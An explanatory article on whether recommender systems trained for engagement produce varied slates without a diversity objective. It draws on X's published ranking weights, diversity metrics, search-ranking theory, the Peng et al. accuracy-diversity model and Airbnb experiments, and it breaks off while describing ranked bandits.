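# Whether recommender systems trained for engagement produce varied content without being told to

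## What engagement training optimises, and what diversity can mean

A recommender system is software that chooses the few items a person sees from a catalogue too large to look through. Recommenders order the posts in a social media feed, the films on a streaming service's home page and the stories in a news app. Companies mostly build them by training a statistical model on records of how people responded to earlier items, such as what they clicked, how long they watched, how far they scrolled and whether they came back the next day. Engineers call these behaviours engagement. If the model predicts engagement well, ranking items by its predictions will increase engagement.

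That description does not include variety. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023), in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, count narrow feeds among the classic criticisms of recommenders. But people tire of repetition, so training a system to hold their attention might produce variety as a by-product. Research has not settled whether it does. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, ran a large experiment at the streaming service Spotify whose result conflicted with an earlier experiment's. They attribute the conflict to differences in the diversity measures, algorithms and settings.

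### How a recommender fills a slate

A slate is the set of items a recommender shows at one time, such as ten podcasts on a shelf or the first screens of a feed. Large services fill the slate in stages because running a complex model over the whole catalogue at every visit would take too long. *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the usual cascade, in which each stage narrows the set of candidates and uses a more sophisticated model than the one before. X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed.

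Candidate retrieval comes first. In the description that accompanies its code, X (2026) lists the accounts a user follows and all other accounts as the two main sources of posts. For posts from other accounts, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers and a second network does the same for each post. The system then multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and keeps the posts with the highest totals. At this stage, finding the relevant items matters more than keeping out irrelevant ones, according to *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025), since later stages can remove items but cannot add ones that retrieval missed. Retrieval therefore limits variety, because if the pool holds only football, no later stage can put a cooking video on the slate.

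Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. The remaining posts go to the scoring stage, where a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) uses the user's history to estimate how likely the user is to like, share or reply to each one. X deliberately prevents the network from comparing candidates, so a post's score doesn't depend on what else is in the pool, and X can store and reuse it.

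This makes X's scorer a pointwise model, which scores each item for a user regardless of the other items on the slate. Two nearly identical posts will get nearly identical scores, so if one lands near the top, the other will too. Engineers could instead use a set-level objective, which depends on the whole slate, such as the chance that the user clicks at least one item.

The last steps are ordering and adjustment. The simplest systems sort the candidates by score and show the top few. Most large services also re-rank them. *E2E-GRec* (2025), a paper on training recommender systems, describes the common arrangement, in which the ranking stage optimises clicks or viewing time and the re-ranking stage brings in diversity, fairness and revenue. Because a separate component handles variety in a typical deployed system, anyone studying the effect of engagement training alone has to look at the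 results before re-ranking.

### What goes into the score

X's model predicts many actions, and a formula combines them into one number:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

In August 2026 X published the weights it was using. Antipov (2026) went through them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). Opening a photo or video had a weight of 0.05, a like 0.5, a repost 1, following the author 4, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. The negative weights were much larger: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post.

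Suppose, for example, that a user has a 10% chance of liking a joke, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.1% chance of marking it "not interested". The joke's score is 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.043, or about 0.057. A political argument with a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.2% chance of "not interested" scores 0.02 + 0.20 − 0.086, or about 0.134. The argument ranks well above the joke despite having less than half the expected likes. But if its chance of "not interested" doubles to 0.4%, its score drops to about 0.047 and the joke ranks higher.

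These weights multiply the estimated chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of actions already taken. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a large weight they would hardly affect the ranking. When the weights came out, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. That claim spread until X's developers added a note the next day.

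People choose the weights and keep changing them. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and relies mainly on the transformer. But the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale found that the code X released in May 2026 still adds up 22 actions using weights tuned by engineers. In 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets in Twitter's formula, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. By August 2026, a reply counted as much as five reposts.

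The changes can also be hard to interpret. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the public code from early December 2026, Mick tracked the "not interested" penalty from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from about 86 likes to about 79.

The signals that platforms train on also change. In October 2026 Elon Musk announced that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). "Training for engagement" therefore covers several objectives, so a finding that optimising for clicks favours variety may not hold for replies or minutes watched.

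Whichever of these signals is used, engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that companies optimise in place of the outcome people care about. For example, Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that a person may finish a video out of enjoyment, out of fear, or to check whether it is true, and that watch time alone cannot reliably separate the three.

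### Kinds of diversity and how to measure them

**Slate diversity** is how different the items on one slate are from each other. Early work defined diversity as one minus similarity, as *How to Diversify any Personalized Recommender?* (2024) recounts, and the most widely used measure today extends that idea to a whole list. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey, calls this measure intra-list diversity and defines it as the average distance between all pairs of items on the slate.

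A slate of three heist thrillers and a documentary contains six pairs of films. If the distance is 0 for two films of the same genre and 1 otherwise, the three pairs of thrillers are at distance 0 and the three pairs that include the documentary are at distance 1, so the average is 0.5. Four thrillers would score 0, and four films from four genres would score 1. For a given slate, the score depends entirely on the distance function. If the documentary is about a bank robbery, and a finer measure puts it at 0.5 from each thriller while leaving the thrillers at 0 from each other, the same slate scores 0.25.

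**Individual diversity** is how varied the content is that one person consumes over a period. Holtz and colleagues measured it with Shannon entropy over podcast categories:

H = −Σ s × ln(s)

Here s is the share of the person's listening in a category, and the sum runs over all the categories. Someone who plays four comedy podcasts has an entropy of 0. Three comedies and a news programme give 0.56, two of each give 0.69, and one podcast from each of four categories gives 1.39. Spotify had thirteen categories at the time, so the maximum was about 2.56. When a podcast had several labels, the researchers split the stream evenly among them.

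The variety within each slate and the variety in what a user plays over time are separate, and either can be high while the other is zero. If a service shows a user one comedy, one news programme and one sports programme every day, and the user plays only the comedy, every slate is as varied as the categories allow but what the user plays has no variety. If the service instead offers only football on Monday, only cooking on Tuesday and only history on Wednesday, a user who plays something each day has a varied week from three uniform slates.

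**Aggregate diversity** is how widely consumption is spread over items or categories across all users. Researchers also apply the term to recommendations. Some use it more narrowly, as in *A new system-wide diversity measure for recommendations with efficient algorithms* (2018), where it means the number of items that at least one user gets to see. *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity* (2017) warns that such a count can mislead badly when users far outnumber items. Suppose a service with four films makes a hundred recommendations, 97 of them for one film and one for each of the others. Coverage is still perfect, because every film has been shown to someone.

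The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, catches this. Arrange the n items from least to most popular, and let p be the share of the item in position j:

G = Σ (2j − n − 1) × p / (n − 1)

The index is 0 when all items have equal shares and 1 when a single item takes everything. *Popularity Bias in Recommendation* (2020) gives the same end points, but its printed formula has an extra "1 −" in front, which would give 1 for perfect equality. For the hundred recommendations above, the index is 0.96. Real recommenders also score high. *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity* describes their output as more unequal than the typical distribution of wealth within a country. The Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the shares, also rises with concentration.

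Individual and aggregate diversity can move in opposite directions, as an example from Holtz and colleagues shows. Four users each consume a different item (A, B, C or D). After a recommender is introduced, all four consume both A and B. If each item counts as its own category, the measures are as follows.

| Measure | Before: A, B, C and D, one user each | After: every user consumes A and B |
|---|---|---|
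| Entropy of one person's consumption | 0 | 0.69 |
| Entropy of everyone's consumption together | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Gini index across items | 0 | 0.67 |
| Herfindahl index across items | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Items that anyone consumes | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Every person now consumes a wider range of content, but half the catalogue has lost its whole audience. This change should please a critic who worries about people stuck with a single interest, but not the makers of C and D. Reading the table from right to left gives the opposite case, in which each person's range narrows while consumption across the population becomes more varied. Holtz and colleagues found that Spotify's personalised podcast recommendations pushed listening in this second direction.

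None of the measures above captures **variety of viewpoint** unless somebody first labels the items by viewpoint. Articles on tax, football, cooking, health and film can all come from one political camp, while a distance function that looks only at topic would score five columns on the same tax at zero even if each came from a different camp. *How to Diversify any Personalized Recommender?* separates descriptive measures, such as pairwise distance and the Gini index, from normative ones, which judge what people encounter against principles for a particular domain. For news, those principles depend on how one thinks democracy ought to work, as Bengani and colleagues put it, so the choice of measure is partly political.

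### What "without diversity as an objective" can mean

Strictly, a recommender produces variety "without being told to" only if it has no diversity term in its training and no diversity rule anywhere else. Hardly any large service meets this definition. Bengani and colleagues report that most real-world recommenders run some diversification step before users see the list, often to prevent monotony. Even a filter that removes duplicates and posts already seen is a small variety rule, though people don't usually call it one.

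On a looser reading, only the training has to be free of instructions about diversity. The model learns from engagement alone, and a separate rule spreads out the results afterwards. X fits this description because its training signals are all user actions, and after scoring, the software marks down repeated authors and separates similar posts. Variety in X's feed is therefore very weak evidence about engagement training, since the rule could account for all of it. The rule can also affect training, because the model learns from how users responded to lists of posts that the rule had already spread out. Its data therefore contain fewer runs of similar posts than an unadjusted feed would have produced.

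The phrase can also cover a system that has no diversity term or rule but receives inputs describing how items resemble each other. For example, a click model might receive the genre of each film along with the genres of the films above it on the slate. If users rarely click the third thriller in a row, the model can learn to give that film a lower score. The designers never made variety a goal, but they supplied the information the model needs to detect repetition. A pointwise model without that information cannot lower an item's score for resembling its neighbour, however much users dislike repeats. Arguments about whether variety "emerges" from engagement training often stem from this difference in inputs more than from the objective.

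### More diverse than what?

A claim that a recommender narrows or widens what people see also needs a comparison, and the choice of comparison can reverse the answer. Suppose that 60% of a catalogue is comedy, 20% news and 20% sport. Random picks would give each user an entropy of about 0.95 over time. A list of the most popular items might be all comedy, with an entropy of 0. If a personalised recommender learns that a user likes comedy and sport equally and serves half of each, that user's entropy is 0.69. The recommender has narrowed what the user sees compared with random picks, but widened it compared with the list of popular items.

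Each of the usual baselines has limitations. Random selection shows what the catalogue contains, but no service would run it for long. A popularity list is also a product of engagement, pooled across people. In the Spotify experiment, the control group saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age bracket and country, so the study measures the effect of finer personalisation rather than the effect of recommendation compared with none. A chronological feed depends on whom the user follows and how often those accounts post, and one account that posts forty times a day can fill it. When a company tests a new algorithm against its old one, both may include the same diversity rule, in which case the test measures only the effect of the change.

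Human editors' choices are another possible baseline. Bengani and colleagues cite an audit of Apple News in which three outlets supplied more than 45% of the stories in the algorithmic "trending" section. In the "top stories" section, which people chose, the top three supplied 24%. The gap is informative, although the two sections also had different purposes. They also cite a study of Google News in Germany, where eleven outlets accounted for 86% of the articles over six days. It is hard to tell whether the algorithm made the news more concentrated without knowing what readers would have seen otherwise. Bengani and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed baseline.

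The effect of engagement training would be clearest in a comparison that changed only the training signal or the model's inputs and kept the catalogue, the retrieval stage and the adjustment rules fixed. Studies of deployed systems seldom do this, because companies tend to change several parts at once.

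## Why the slate most likely to satisfy a user is often a varied one

Companies seldom compare objectives while keeping the catalogue fixed, but the comparison is easy to make in theory. Researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, have worked on this problem since the 1960s, and much of their theory also applies to recommenders. It predicts a varied slate, even if the designer doesn't care about variety, when three conditions all hold: the system doesn't know exactly what the user wants, the user needs only a few good items, and the objective depends on the slate as a whole.

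### Ranking by probability, and where it fails

A natural way to order search results is to estimate how likely each document is to be relevant and put the most likely first. According to the probability ranking principle, no other order serves the user better, given the same data. *Probabilistic Retrieval*, a textbook chapter, traces the principle to 1964. X's scoring stage works similarly.

The proof is short if the goal is to show as many relevant documents as possible. The expected number of relevant documents on a slate is the sum of their separate probabilities:

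E[relevant documents] = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Replacing any document with a less likely one lowers the sum, so the n most likely documents make the best slate. This is true even if the documents are near copies of each other, because expected values add up whether or not the events are related. Order can also matter, since people pay less attention to lower positions. *Learning To Rank Diversely At Airbnb* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2022) shows that sorting by probability is still best. If a more likely listing sits below a less likely one, swapping them raises expected bookings by the difference in booking probability times the difference in attention.

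The weak point of the probability ranking principle is its assumption that one document's relevance does not depend on the others. The textbook chapter quotes Goffman's early objection that reading one document can raise or lower the value of the rest. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions, and traced the main problem to the way it treats each document independently. Gordon and Lenk (1992), in *When is the probability ranking principle suboptimal?*, later gave three requirements: calibrated probabilities, independent judgements of relevance, and certainty about the probabilities.

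*Less is More* (Chen and Karger, 2006) uses the query "Trojan horse" to show what goes wrong. Suppose 60% of the people who type it mean the malware and 40% mean the wooden horse of Greek myth. Suppose also that a page on the right meaning has a 50% chance of giving the searcher what they need, and a page on the wrong meaning has no chance. Each malware page then has a 30% chance of being useful, and each myth page has a 20% chance. The options for filling two slots compare as follows.

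| Slate | Expected number of useful pages | Chance of at least one useful page |
|---|---|---|
| Two malware pages | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| One malware page, one myth page | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The mixed slate contains fewer useful pages on average, but more searchers find at least one. With two malware pages, 15% of searchers find both useful, and those who needed only one answer gain nothing from the second. The probability ranking principle therefore gives the right slate if every useful page counts, but the wrong one if a single useful page is enough.

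### Choosing each item as if the earlier ones had failed

Chen and Karger worked out how to build a slate when the goal is at least one relevant document. Finding the best possible slate is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for large collections. They therefore fill the slots one at a time. The document with the highest probability goes first, as usual. For the second slot, they split the chance of success into two parts:

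P(at least one relevant) = P(first relevant) + P(first not relevant) × P(second relevant, given that the first is not)

Only the last factor depends on which document comes second, so the best second document is the one most likely to be relevant if the first is not. By the same reasoning, the best third document is the one most likely to be relevant if neither of the first two is, and so on down the slate.

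For the query "Trojan horse", the rule puts a malware page first. Out of 100 searchers, 60 want malware and 40 want the myth, and the first page satisfies 30 of the 60. Another malware page would satisfy 15 of the remaining 30, while a myth page would satisfy 20 of the 40, so the myth page goes second. That leaves 30 who want malware and 20 who want the myth, so the third page is about malware, and the two meanings keep alternating. A long slate is therefore split evenly, even though malware is the more common meaning.

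This calculation produces variety without measuring how different two pages are. It treats a failure as evidence, so if a malware page didn't help, the searcher more likely meant something else. Chen and Karger implement this with a simple text model that compares the words typical of relevant documents with those typical of irrelevant ones. Each time they put a document on the slate, they add it to the examples of irrelevant text, which lowers the scores of similarly worded documents.

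The same derivation leads to the opposite conclusion if the goal is a slate on which every document is relevant. One irrelevant document is then enough for the slate to fail, so each choice should assume that all earlier ones were relevant, which favors documents similar to those already chosen.

Chen and Karger called the added variety "unplanned". Earlier methods included a term for diversity, which designers tuned by hand in the hope that it would help users. In their method, the variety follows from the objective. This is instrumental diversity, meaning that the system supplies variety only because, and only as far as, it raises the objective.

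### Tests on search collections

The tests used data from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a programme that provides shared documents, queries and human judgements of relevance. Chen and Karger tuned their method on one set of queries and tested it on others. In each test, the method picked ten documents from the 100 that ordinary probability ranking had placed highest.

The largest test had 249 queries and about 528,000 documents. The share of queries with at least one relevant document in the top ten rose from 0.791 to 0.835, or about eleven more queries. This increase was statistically significant at the 5% level. Precision, the share of the ten documents that were relevant, fell from 0.333 to 0.269. A typical user therefore got fewer relevant documents but was less likely to get none.

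The version built to make all ten documents relevant showed the reverse pattern. All ten were relevant on 8.4% of queries, compared with 2.0% for ordinary ranking, but it found at least one relevant document on only 67.1%. Each method did best on the measure it was built for, and improving one measure lowered the other.

A test with labelled subtopics measured variety more directly, though it had only 20 topics, with between 7 and 56 subtopics each. Changing the objective raised the share of subtopics covered by the top ten results from 0.234 to 0.315. But a system by Zhai and colleagues had covered 0.464 on the same task with no diversity step, and adding one had raised that to 0.465 at best. Chen and Karger attributed the gap to the other group's better underlying model of relevance. A better model would therefore have improved coverage more than changing the objective did.

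Another kind of evidence comes from judges who disagreed about which documents were relevant. The average number of judges who found at least one relevant document rose from 1.94 to 2.12 on 49 topics with three independent judges, and from 1.28 to 1.62 on 50 topics with two judges. A similar problem arises when a recommender can't identify which of several kinds of user it is serving.

Chen and Karger generalised these results into the Expected Metric Principle, which is to choose a measure of success and then optimise its expected value. They acknowledged that this amounts to teaching to the test, and that it helps only when the measure captures what people want from the system.

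### How many good items the user needs

"At least one" and "all ten" are extremes, and most uses of a recommender fall somewhere between them. Sanner, Guo and colleagues (2011), in *Diverse Retrieval via Greedy Optimization of Expected 1-call@k*, started with the case of one. They replaced the text model with explicit subtopics and counted an item as relevant exactly when its subtopic matched the one the user had in mind. The rule for choosing the next item then becomes:

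score = Σ P(user wants t) × P(item covers t) × (1 − P(slate already covers t))

The sum runs over all subtopics t. Multiplying out the bracket gives two terms, one for the item's relevance and one that subtracts whatever the slate already covers. The result looks very much like maximal marginal relevance, a rule that Carbonell and Goldstein had designed by hand in 1998:

score = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already chosen

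Designers normally tune λ until the lists look right, but the derivation by Sanner and colleagues gives a value of 0.5. They compared the two rules on three sets of queries (17, 50 and 50) and found no statistically significant difference. This makes it harder to distinguish variety that a designer asks for from variety that emerges. A company that adds a "diversity term" to its re-ranking stage may, without knowing it, be approximating the slate most likely to contain at least one success.

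Lim, Sanner and Guo (2012), in *On the Mathematical Relationship between Expected n-call@k and the Relevance vs. Diversity*, extended the derivation to users who need at least k relevant items:

λ = k / (k + 1)

The remaining weight, 1/(k + 1), goes to avoiding redundancy. It is a half when one item is enough, a third for two items and a tenth for nine. The formula relies on the strong assumptions that each document covers a single subtopic, that about k relevant items are already on the slate, and that each subtopic has a probability of either 0 or 1 of being the one the user wants. Taken literally, the last assumption removes the uncertainty that made variety useful, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to the exact mix.

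The formula also leaves out the length of the slate, which matters a great deal in the "Trojan horse" example. Suppose the searcher needs two useful pages. With four slots, it is best to fill all four with pages about malware, which gives a 41% chance of success compared with 25% for an even split. With ten slots, an even split is best, at 81% compared with 59% for malware alone. The best mix depends on how much of the slate the user needs to find useful.

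### Seventy per cent romance

Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) applied the argument to recommenders in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* and calculated how much variety to expect. Designers had long treated accuracy and diversity as competing goals, and Peng and colleagues asked why the two should conflict if people like variety.

In the model, items come in types, such as film genres. On each occasion the user wants exactly one type and gets no value from the others. The recommender knows only how likely the user is to want each type. Each item of the wanted type has a random value, and the recommender knows the distribution of these values but not the values themselves. It recommends n items, and the user gets the value of the best k. The consumption constraint, k, is the maximum number of recommended items the user can use, such as one film in an evening.

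The main example comes from Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix. In it, a user watches romance films 70% of the time and action films 30%. Steck worried that an algorithm built for accuracy might recommend only romance, so he proposed a standard called calibration, under which the recommendations should also be about 70% romance and 30% action.

Suppose the list has ten slots and the values of films from the wanted genre follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Most films are then below average, and a few are worth several times the average. If the list includes *a* films from that genre, the best of them has an expected value of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*a*, so each extra film adds less than the one before.

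The user wants romance with probability 0.7, so the first romance film adds 0.7 to the expected value of the best film on the list, the second adds 0.35 and the third would add 0.23. The first action film adds 0.3, more than the third romance film would, so it takes the third slot. Filling all ten slots this way gives seven romance films and three action films.

| Romance / action | Expected value of the best film | Expected total value of all ten |
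|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 2.05 | 7.0 |
| 9 / 1 | 2.28 | 6.6 |
| 7 / 3 | 2.37 | 5.8 |
| 5 / 5 | 2.28 | 5.0 |

A service that judges a slate by its best film should therefore choose exactly Steck's mix, even without being told to match the user's history. The table shows that the first action film alone brings almost three quarters of the possible gain. A service that instead adds up the value of all ten films should recommend only romance, because a romance film is worth 0.7 on average and an action film 0.3.

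The best mix shifts abruptly toward romance as the user watches more films. With the same ten slots, 7/3 is still the best split for someone who will watch two or three, 9/1 is best for someone who will watch four, and all romance is best for someone who will watch five or more. In this example, diversity disappears well before the user watches the whole slate.

Peng and colleagues read this result as a criticism of the usual accuracy measures, which count every recommended item as though the user could consume them all. They do not conclude that uniform slates are good for people who do use everything on them, because their model leaves out fairness, a liking for variety itself, and other reasons to diversify. In the version they published in 2024, they add that diversity may reduce accuracy and still make recommendations more useful to the user.

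### How the spread of values changes the mix

The match with Steck's 70/30 depends on the exponential distribution. Peng and colleagues prove a more general result for a slate that grows long while k stays fixed. If every type has the same distribution of values, the share of the slate that goes to type t approaches

share of t = pₜ^γ / Σ pᵢ^γ

where pₜ is the probability that the user wants type t and the sum runs over all types. The power γ depends on how the very best items compare with the rest. When γ is 0, all types get equal space. When it is 1, each type gets space in proportion to its probability. As γ grows, the most likely type takes over the slate. For the user who wants romance 70% of the time, the shares are as follows.

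| Value of a film from the wanted genre | γ | Romance share of a long slate |
|---|---|---|
| Either satisfies or doesn't, with the same chance for every film | 0 | 50% |
| Uniform between zero and a maximum | 1/2 | 60% |
| Exponential | 1 | 70% |
| Pareto with α = 3 | 3/2 | 78% |
| Pareto with α = 2 | 2 | 84% |

A Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that most values are modest but a few are enormous, and a lower α makes the enormous ones more common. The pattern arises from how fast the best item improves as the slate includes more of one type. With uniform values between 0 and 1, the best of five films has an expected value of 0.83 and the best of ten has 0.91, so the last five romance films add little and action films can replace them. With a Pareto distribution and α = 2, the expected best value grows roughly with the square root of the number of films. Doubling the number of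 romance films then raises it by about 40% however many there are already, so it remains worthwhile to add more films from the genre the user most likely wants.

This matters for engagement because a platform can choose a measure with a light tail or a heavy one. Clicks have a light tail, since each either happens or doesn't, but viewing time can run from seconds to hours. If a few items hold people far longer than the rest, a system that maximises the longest view gains less from varying the slate than one that maximises the chance of a click. This is an inference from the model, and Peng and colleagues did not test it on viewing data.

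Real slates are also short, which means a strong favourite can crowd out everything else. Suppose that a user wants comedy with probability 0.9 and action with probability 0.1, and that any film of the wanted genre has a 40% chance of satisfying them. The formula gives a split that approaches even as the slate grows, but the first five slots should all go to comedy. Action should get the sixth slot, and three of the first ten. Peng and colleagues simulated short slates with the same 40% chance and also found less varied lists when one type was much more popular than the other. They also proved that, for uniformly distributed values, the predicted mix is nearly right on slates of moderate length.

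Some of the model's simplifications matter less than they might seem to. Peng and colleagues also considered users who might be happy with either of two types. If each film either satisfies or doesn't, and one success is enough, including these users doesn't change the best split, because any mix serves them equally well. In another version, they dropped types and placed users and items on a sphere, where the distance between a user and an item determines the chance of satisfaction. If one success is enough, a long slate should spread its items evenly over the sphere, regardless of how common each taste is.

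### When the system knows what the user wants

Uncertainty about which genre a user wants is a reason to vary the genres recommended, but uncertainty about which film in a genre will satisfy them is a reason to include more films from that genre. If a system can predict with certainty that the user wants romance tonight, it should recommend only romance, so the first reason for variety should weaken as personalisation improves. But predictions about individual films can also become more certain, which allows more variety. If the system could identify the one romance film and the one action film that would satisfy fans of each genre, two of ten slots would cover both cases and the other eight could go to other genres.

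Peng and colleagues show that when one success is enough, the best share of a long slate to give each type of product doesn't depend on how popular the type is. They use a grocery shop as an example. More shoppers want milk than ice cream, yet shops give ice cream far more space. Almost any milk will satisfy a shopper who wants milk, while people who want ice cream tend to have a particular one in mind. If q is the chance that a product satisfies someone who wants its type, each type's share is proportional to 1 / log(1/(1 − q)). With q at 0.8 for milk and 0.2 for ice cream, ice cream should get 88% of the space. A recommender that maximises the chance of one success could therefore fill much of a long slate with the types of item for which it is worst at predicting what will satisfy the user.

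Airbnb provides some evidence from a deployed system. A search there usually ends in one booking or none, so the consumption constraint is tight. Haldar and colleagues explain that the company's older ranking model favoured the majority's preference at every position. Roughly 80% of bookers lean towards cheaper homes and 20% towards better ones. A personalised model could in principle tell the two groups apart, but Airbnb found this hard in practice, so homes that suited the 80% filled the whole first page.

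Their remedy is close to Chen and Karger's rule, except that a model learned it from behaviour. To learn what belongs in the second position, they trained the model only on searches in which the guest did not book the first listing. The model thus learned what people book after turning down the listing above. In an online test against the old ranking, bookings rose by 0.29% and their total value by 0.8%. The variance of prices among the first eight results rose by 3.4%. Almost all the extra bookings came from people using Airbnb for the first time. Haldar and colleagues had expected the gain to come from people with minority tastes. Another likely reason is that the company has no booking history for new users and so knows least about what they want. The gains are small, although the company ranks the change among its most effective of the year.

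Uncertainty also shrinks during a single search. *Managing Diversity in Airbnb Search* (2020), an earlier paper from the company, describes a simple re-ranker for diversity that had a neutral or slightly negative effect in every version. The paper's explanation is that seeing a range of homes helps people at the start but matters less once their preferences have narrowed. A different re-ranker, which spread results over more locations, raised bookings from new users by 1% and stayed in use for more than two years.

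The two Airbnb papers also give opposite interpretations of an increase in listings viewed. When people viewed more listings in the 2020 tests, the company took this as a sign that they had to work harder to find a home. In 2022, Haldar and colleagues reported a 0.46% increase and described it as greater engagement due to greater choice. Bookings could show which interpretation was right in each case, but a platform that trained on views alone would have counted both increases as successes.

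### When clicks do not compete

Someone choosing a film on a weekday evening or a home to rent will pick one, but someone scrolling through a feed may enjoy five football clips in a row, and each one counts towards engagement. If clicking on one clip doesn't make a click on the next less likely, the expected number of clicks is the sum of the separate probabilities. The probability ranking principle then applies, and a football fan's best slate is all football. This model leaves out boredom, so the fifth clip is as welcome as the first. In practice people tire of repetition, which can restore a reason for variety over longer periods.

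If clicks compete, a company can get a varied slate from an ordinary engagement objective. When a user clicks at most once, total clicks equal one if anything on the slate appeals and zero otherwise. Maximising total clicks then means maximising the chance of at least one click, which is an objective for the slate as a whole. A pointwise model chooses the uniform slate because it overestimates how many clicks that slate will get. It predicts 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 clicks for two malware pages, but searchers stop after clicking on one useful page, so the slate gets only 0.45. The model predicts 0.50 clicks for the mixed slate, which does get 0.50. Some learning methods, such as ranked bandits, learn about this competition from the clicks themselves.

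Variety on a slate doesn't prove that a system is hedging in this way. Peng and colleagues also looked at catalogues in which items of the same type differ in known quality. An objective that adds up successes can then favour the best action film over the twentieth-best romance film. If quality within each type falls in proportion to 1/√rank, the additive objective gives romance about 84% of a long slate, while maximising the chance of one success gives an even split. If quality falls in proportion to 1/rank, the additive objective gives a 70/30 split in favour of romance. If it falls faster than that, the two objectives give the same mix. A pointwise recommender with a thin catalogue can therefore look well diversified because it has run out of good romance films.

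### Who gets left out

A slate that maximises the chance of satisfying a user still maximises an average over users. In the example with 90% comedy, a five-item slate contains nothing for the remaining 10%. In *Diversification as Risk Minimization*, Takehi, Diaz and Sakai (2025) make this point about a popular family of diversity measures, which score a slate separately for each possible intent behind a query and then average the scores, weighted by how common each intent is. They prove that if the score for each intent is a simple sum over items, this average equals the ordinary relevance score, so optimising it produces the undiversified ranking.

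The paper's smallest example has two intents, held by 51% and 49% of users, and two slots. Two documents serve only the first group, and two serve only the second. Under nDCG, a standard measure that gives more credit to higher positions, a slate for the first group alone scores 0.510 and a mixed slate 0.502, so the slate that ignores almost half the users ranks higher. (The paper prints 0.600 for the first figure, which does not follow from its definitions.) Maximising the chance that a user finds at least one relevant document would select the mixed slate, because it satisfies everyone.

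The experiments fit that explanation. Takehi and colleagues compared re-ranking methods on two sets of search queries and on film ratings from 42,902 users, with genres as the intents. Under nDCG, optimising the intent-weighted average gave exactly the same results as no diversification in every setting they tried. The established methods worked best when the measure included a limit on what the user needs. They protected minority intents fairly well under expected reciprocal rank, which assumes that a user reads down the list and stops once satisfied.

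To protect rare intents more reliably, Takehi and colleagues replaced the average with the expected loss among the worst-served intents, by default the worst 10%. Their algorithm adds whichever item reduces that loss most. In the best case, with 25 results per query, it cut the loss by 33% while average relevance fell by 2%. But someone has to decide how large a minority to protect and how much the majority should give up, so this protection no longer follows from the goal of satisfying users on average. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own system, which can add variety only where it increases bookings. They write that a company that wants a balance of opposing views on a topic for its own sake needs a different method.

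## What a system trained on clicks can learn about the whole slate

A recommender trained on clicks may never find a varied slate, even when that slate would get the most clicks. Much depends on whether the model receives information about the other items on the slate, and on which item gets the credit when a user clicks.

### Why near-duplicates end up together

A pointwise model learns an item's average click rate across all the slates where it has appeared. Suppose a user clicks on 6% of football clips that come straight after another football clip and 12% of those that don't, while cooking clips get 8% wherever they appear. If a quarter of the football clips in the training data came straight after another one, the model learns an average of 10.5% for football and ranks every football clip above every cooking clip.

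| Slate of five clips | Clicks the model predicts | Clicks the slate gets |
|---|---|---|
| All football | 0.525 | 0.36 |
| Football and cooking in turn, football first | 0.475 | 0.52 |
| All cooking | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The model predicts the most clicks for the slate that gets the fewest, and retraining doesn't solve this. Football clips average only 7.2% on the all-football slates, so a model trained on those results would rank cooking first and fill the slate with it. That slate would do slightly better but still fall well short of the mixed one. A football clip's click rate is 12% in one place and 6% in another, so no single score for it can be right, and more data would only make the average more precise.

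*CAViaR* (Mahajan, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by engineers at Meta, reports that in practice, models trained to predict engagement tend to put very similar videos at the top if the catalogue is large enough.

Companies accept the limitation of scoring each post without considering its neighbours partly because it saves computing. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code X published in August 2026, the system stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes. If the user refreshes the feed in that time and at least 500 of those posts are available, X skips the usual retrieval and scoring. If each score depended on the neighbouring posts, X would have to recalculate it whenever they changed.

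### One learner for each position

*Learning Diverse Rankings with Multi-Armed Bandits* (Radlinski, Kleinberg and Joachims, 2008) showed that a system can learn a varied ranking from clicks alone. A multi-armed bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options whose rewards it doesn't know, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. It has to balance trying unfamiliar options against using the one that has done best so far. In the paper's ranked bandits algorithm, each position on the slate has its own bandit learner, and the options are the pages that could fill that position.

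1. The learner for the first position picks a page.
2. The learner for the second position picks a page, and so on down the slate. If a learner picks a page that is already on the slate, the system fills the position with an arbitrary unused page.
3. The user reads from the top and clicks on one page at most.
4. The learner whose own choice got the click receives a reward of 1. Every other learner receives 0, including any learner whose choice the system replaced.

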